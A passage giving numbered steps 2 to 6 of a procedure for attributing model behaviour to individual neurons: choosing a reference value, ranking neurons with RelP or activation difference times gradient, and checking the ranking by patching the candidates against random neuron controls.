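2. Choose a reference value that fits the question. A matched prompt isolates the difference between two inputs, and an average removes what is specific to one input. Zero is a natural choice only for neurons that are often near zero.
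3. Keep the signs of both the activation and the score. When averaging over many inputs, also average the size of the scores, because a neuron that adds 1 on half the inputs and subtracts 1 on the other half has a mean score of 0.
4. Rank the neurons with RelP or with activation difference times gradient, and treat the result as a list of candidates.
5. Replace the candidates' activations on inputs that played no part in the ranking, first singly and then in groups, since redundant neurons may show an effect only together. Do the same with equally many random neurons from the same layers, and repeat the test with a second reference value.
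6. Replace random groups of the neurons that did not make the list. If some of these groups also have large effects, the ranking has missed something.
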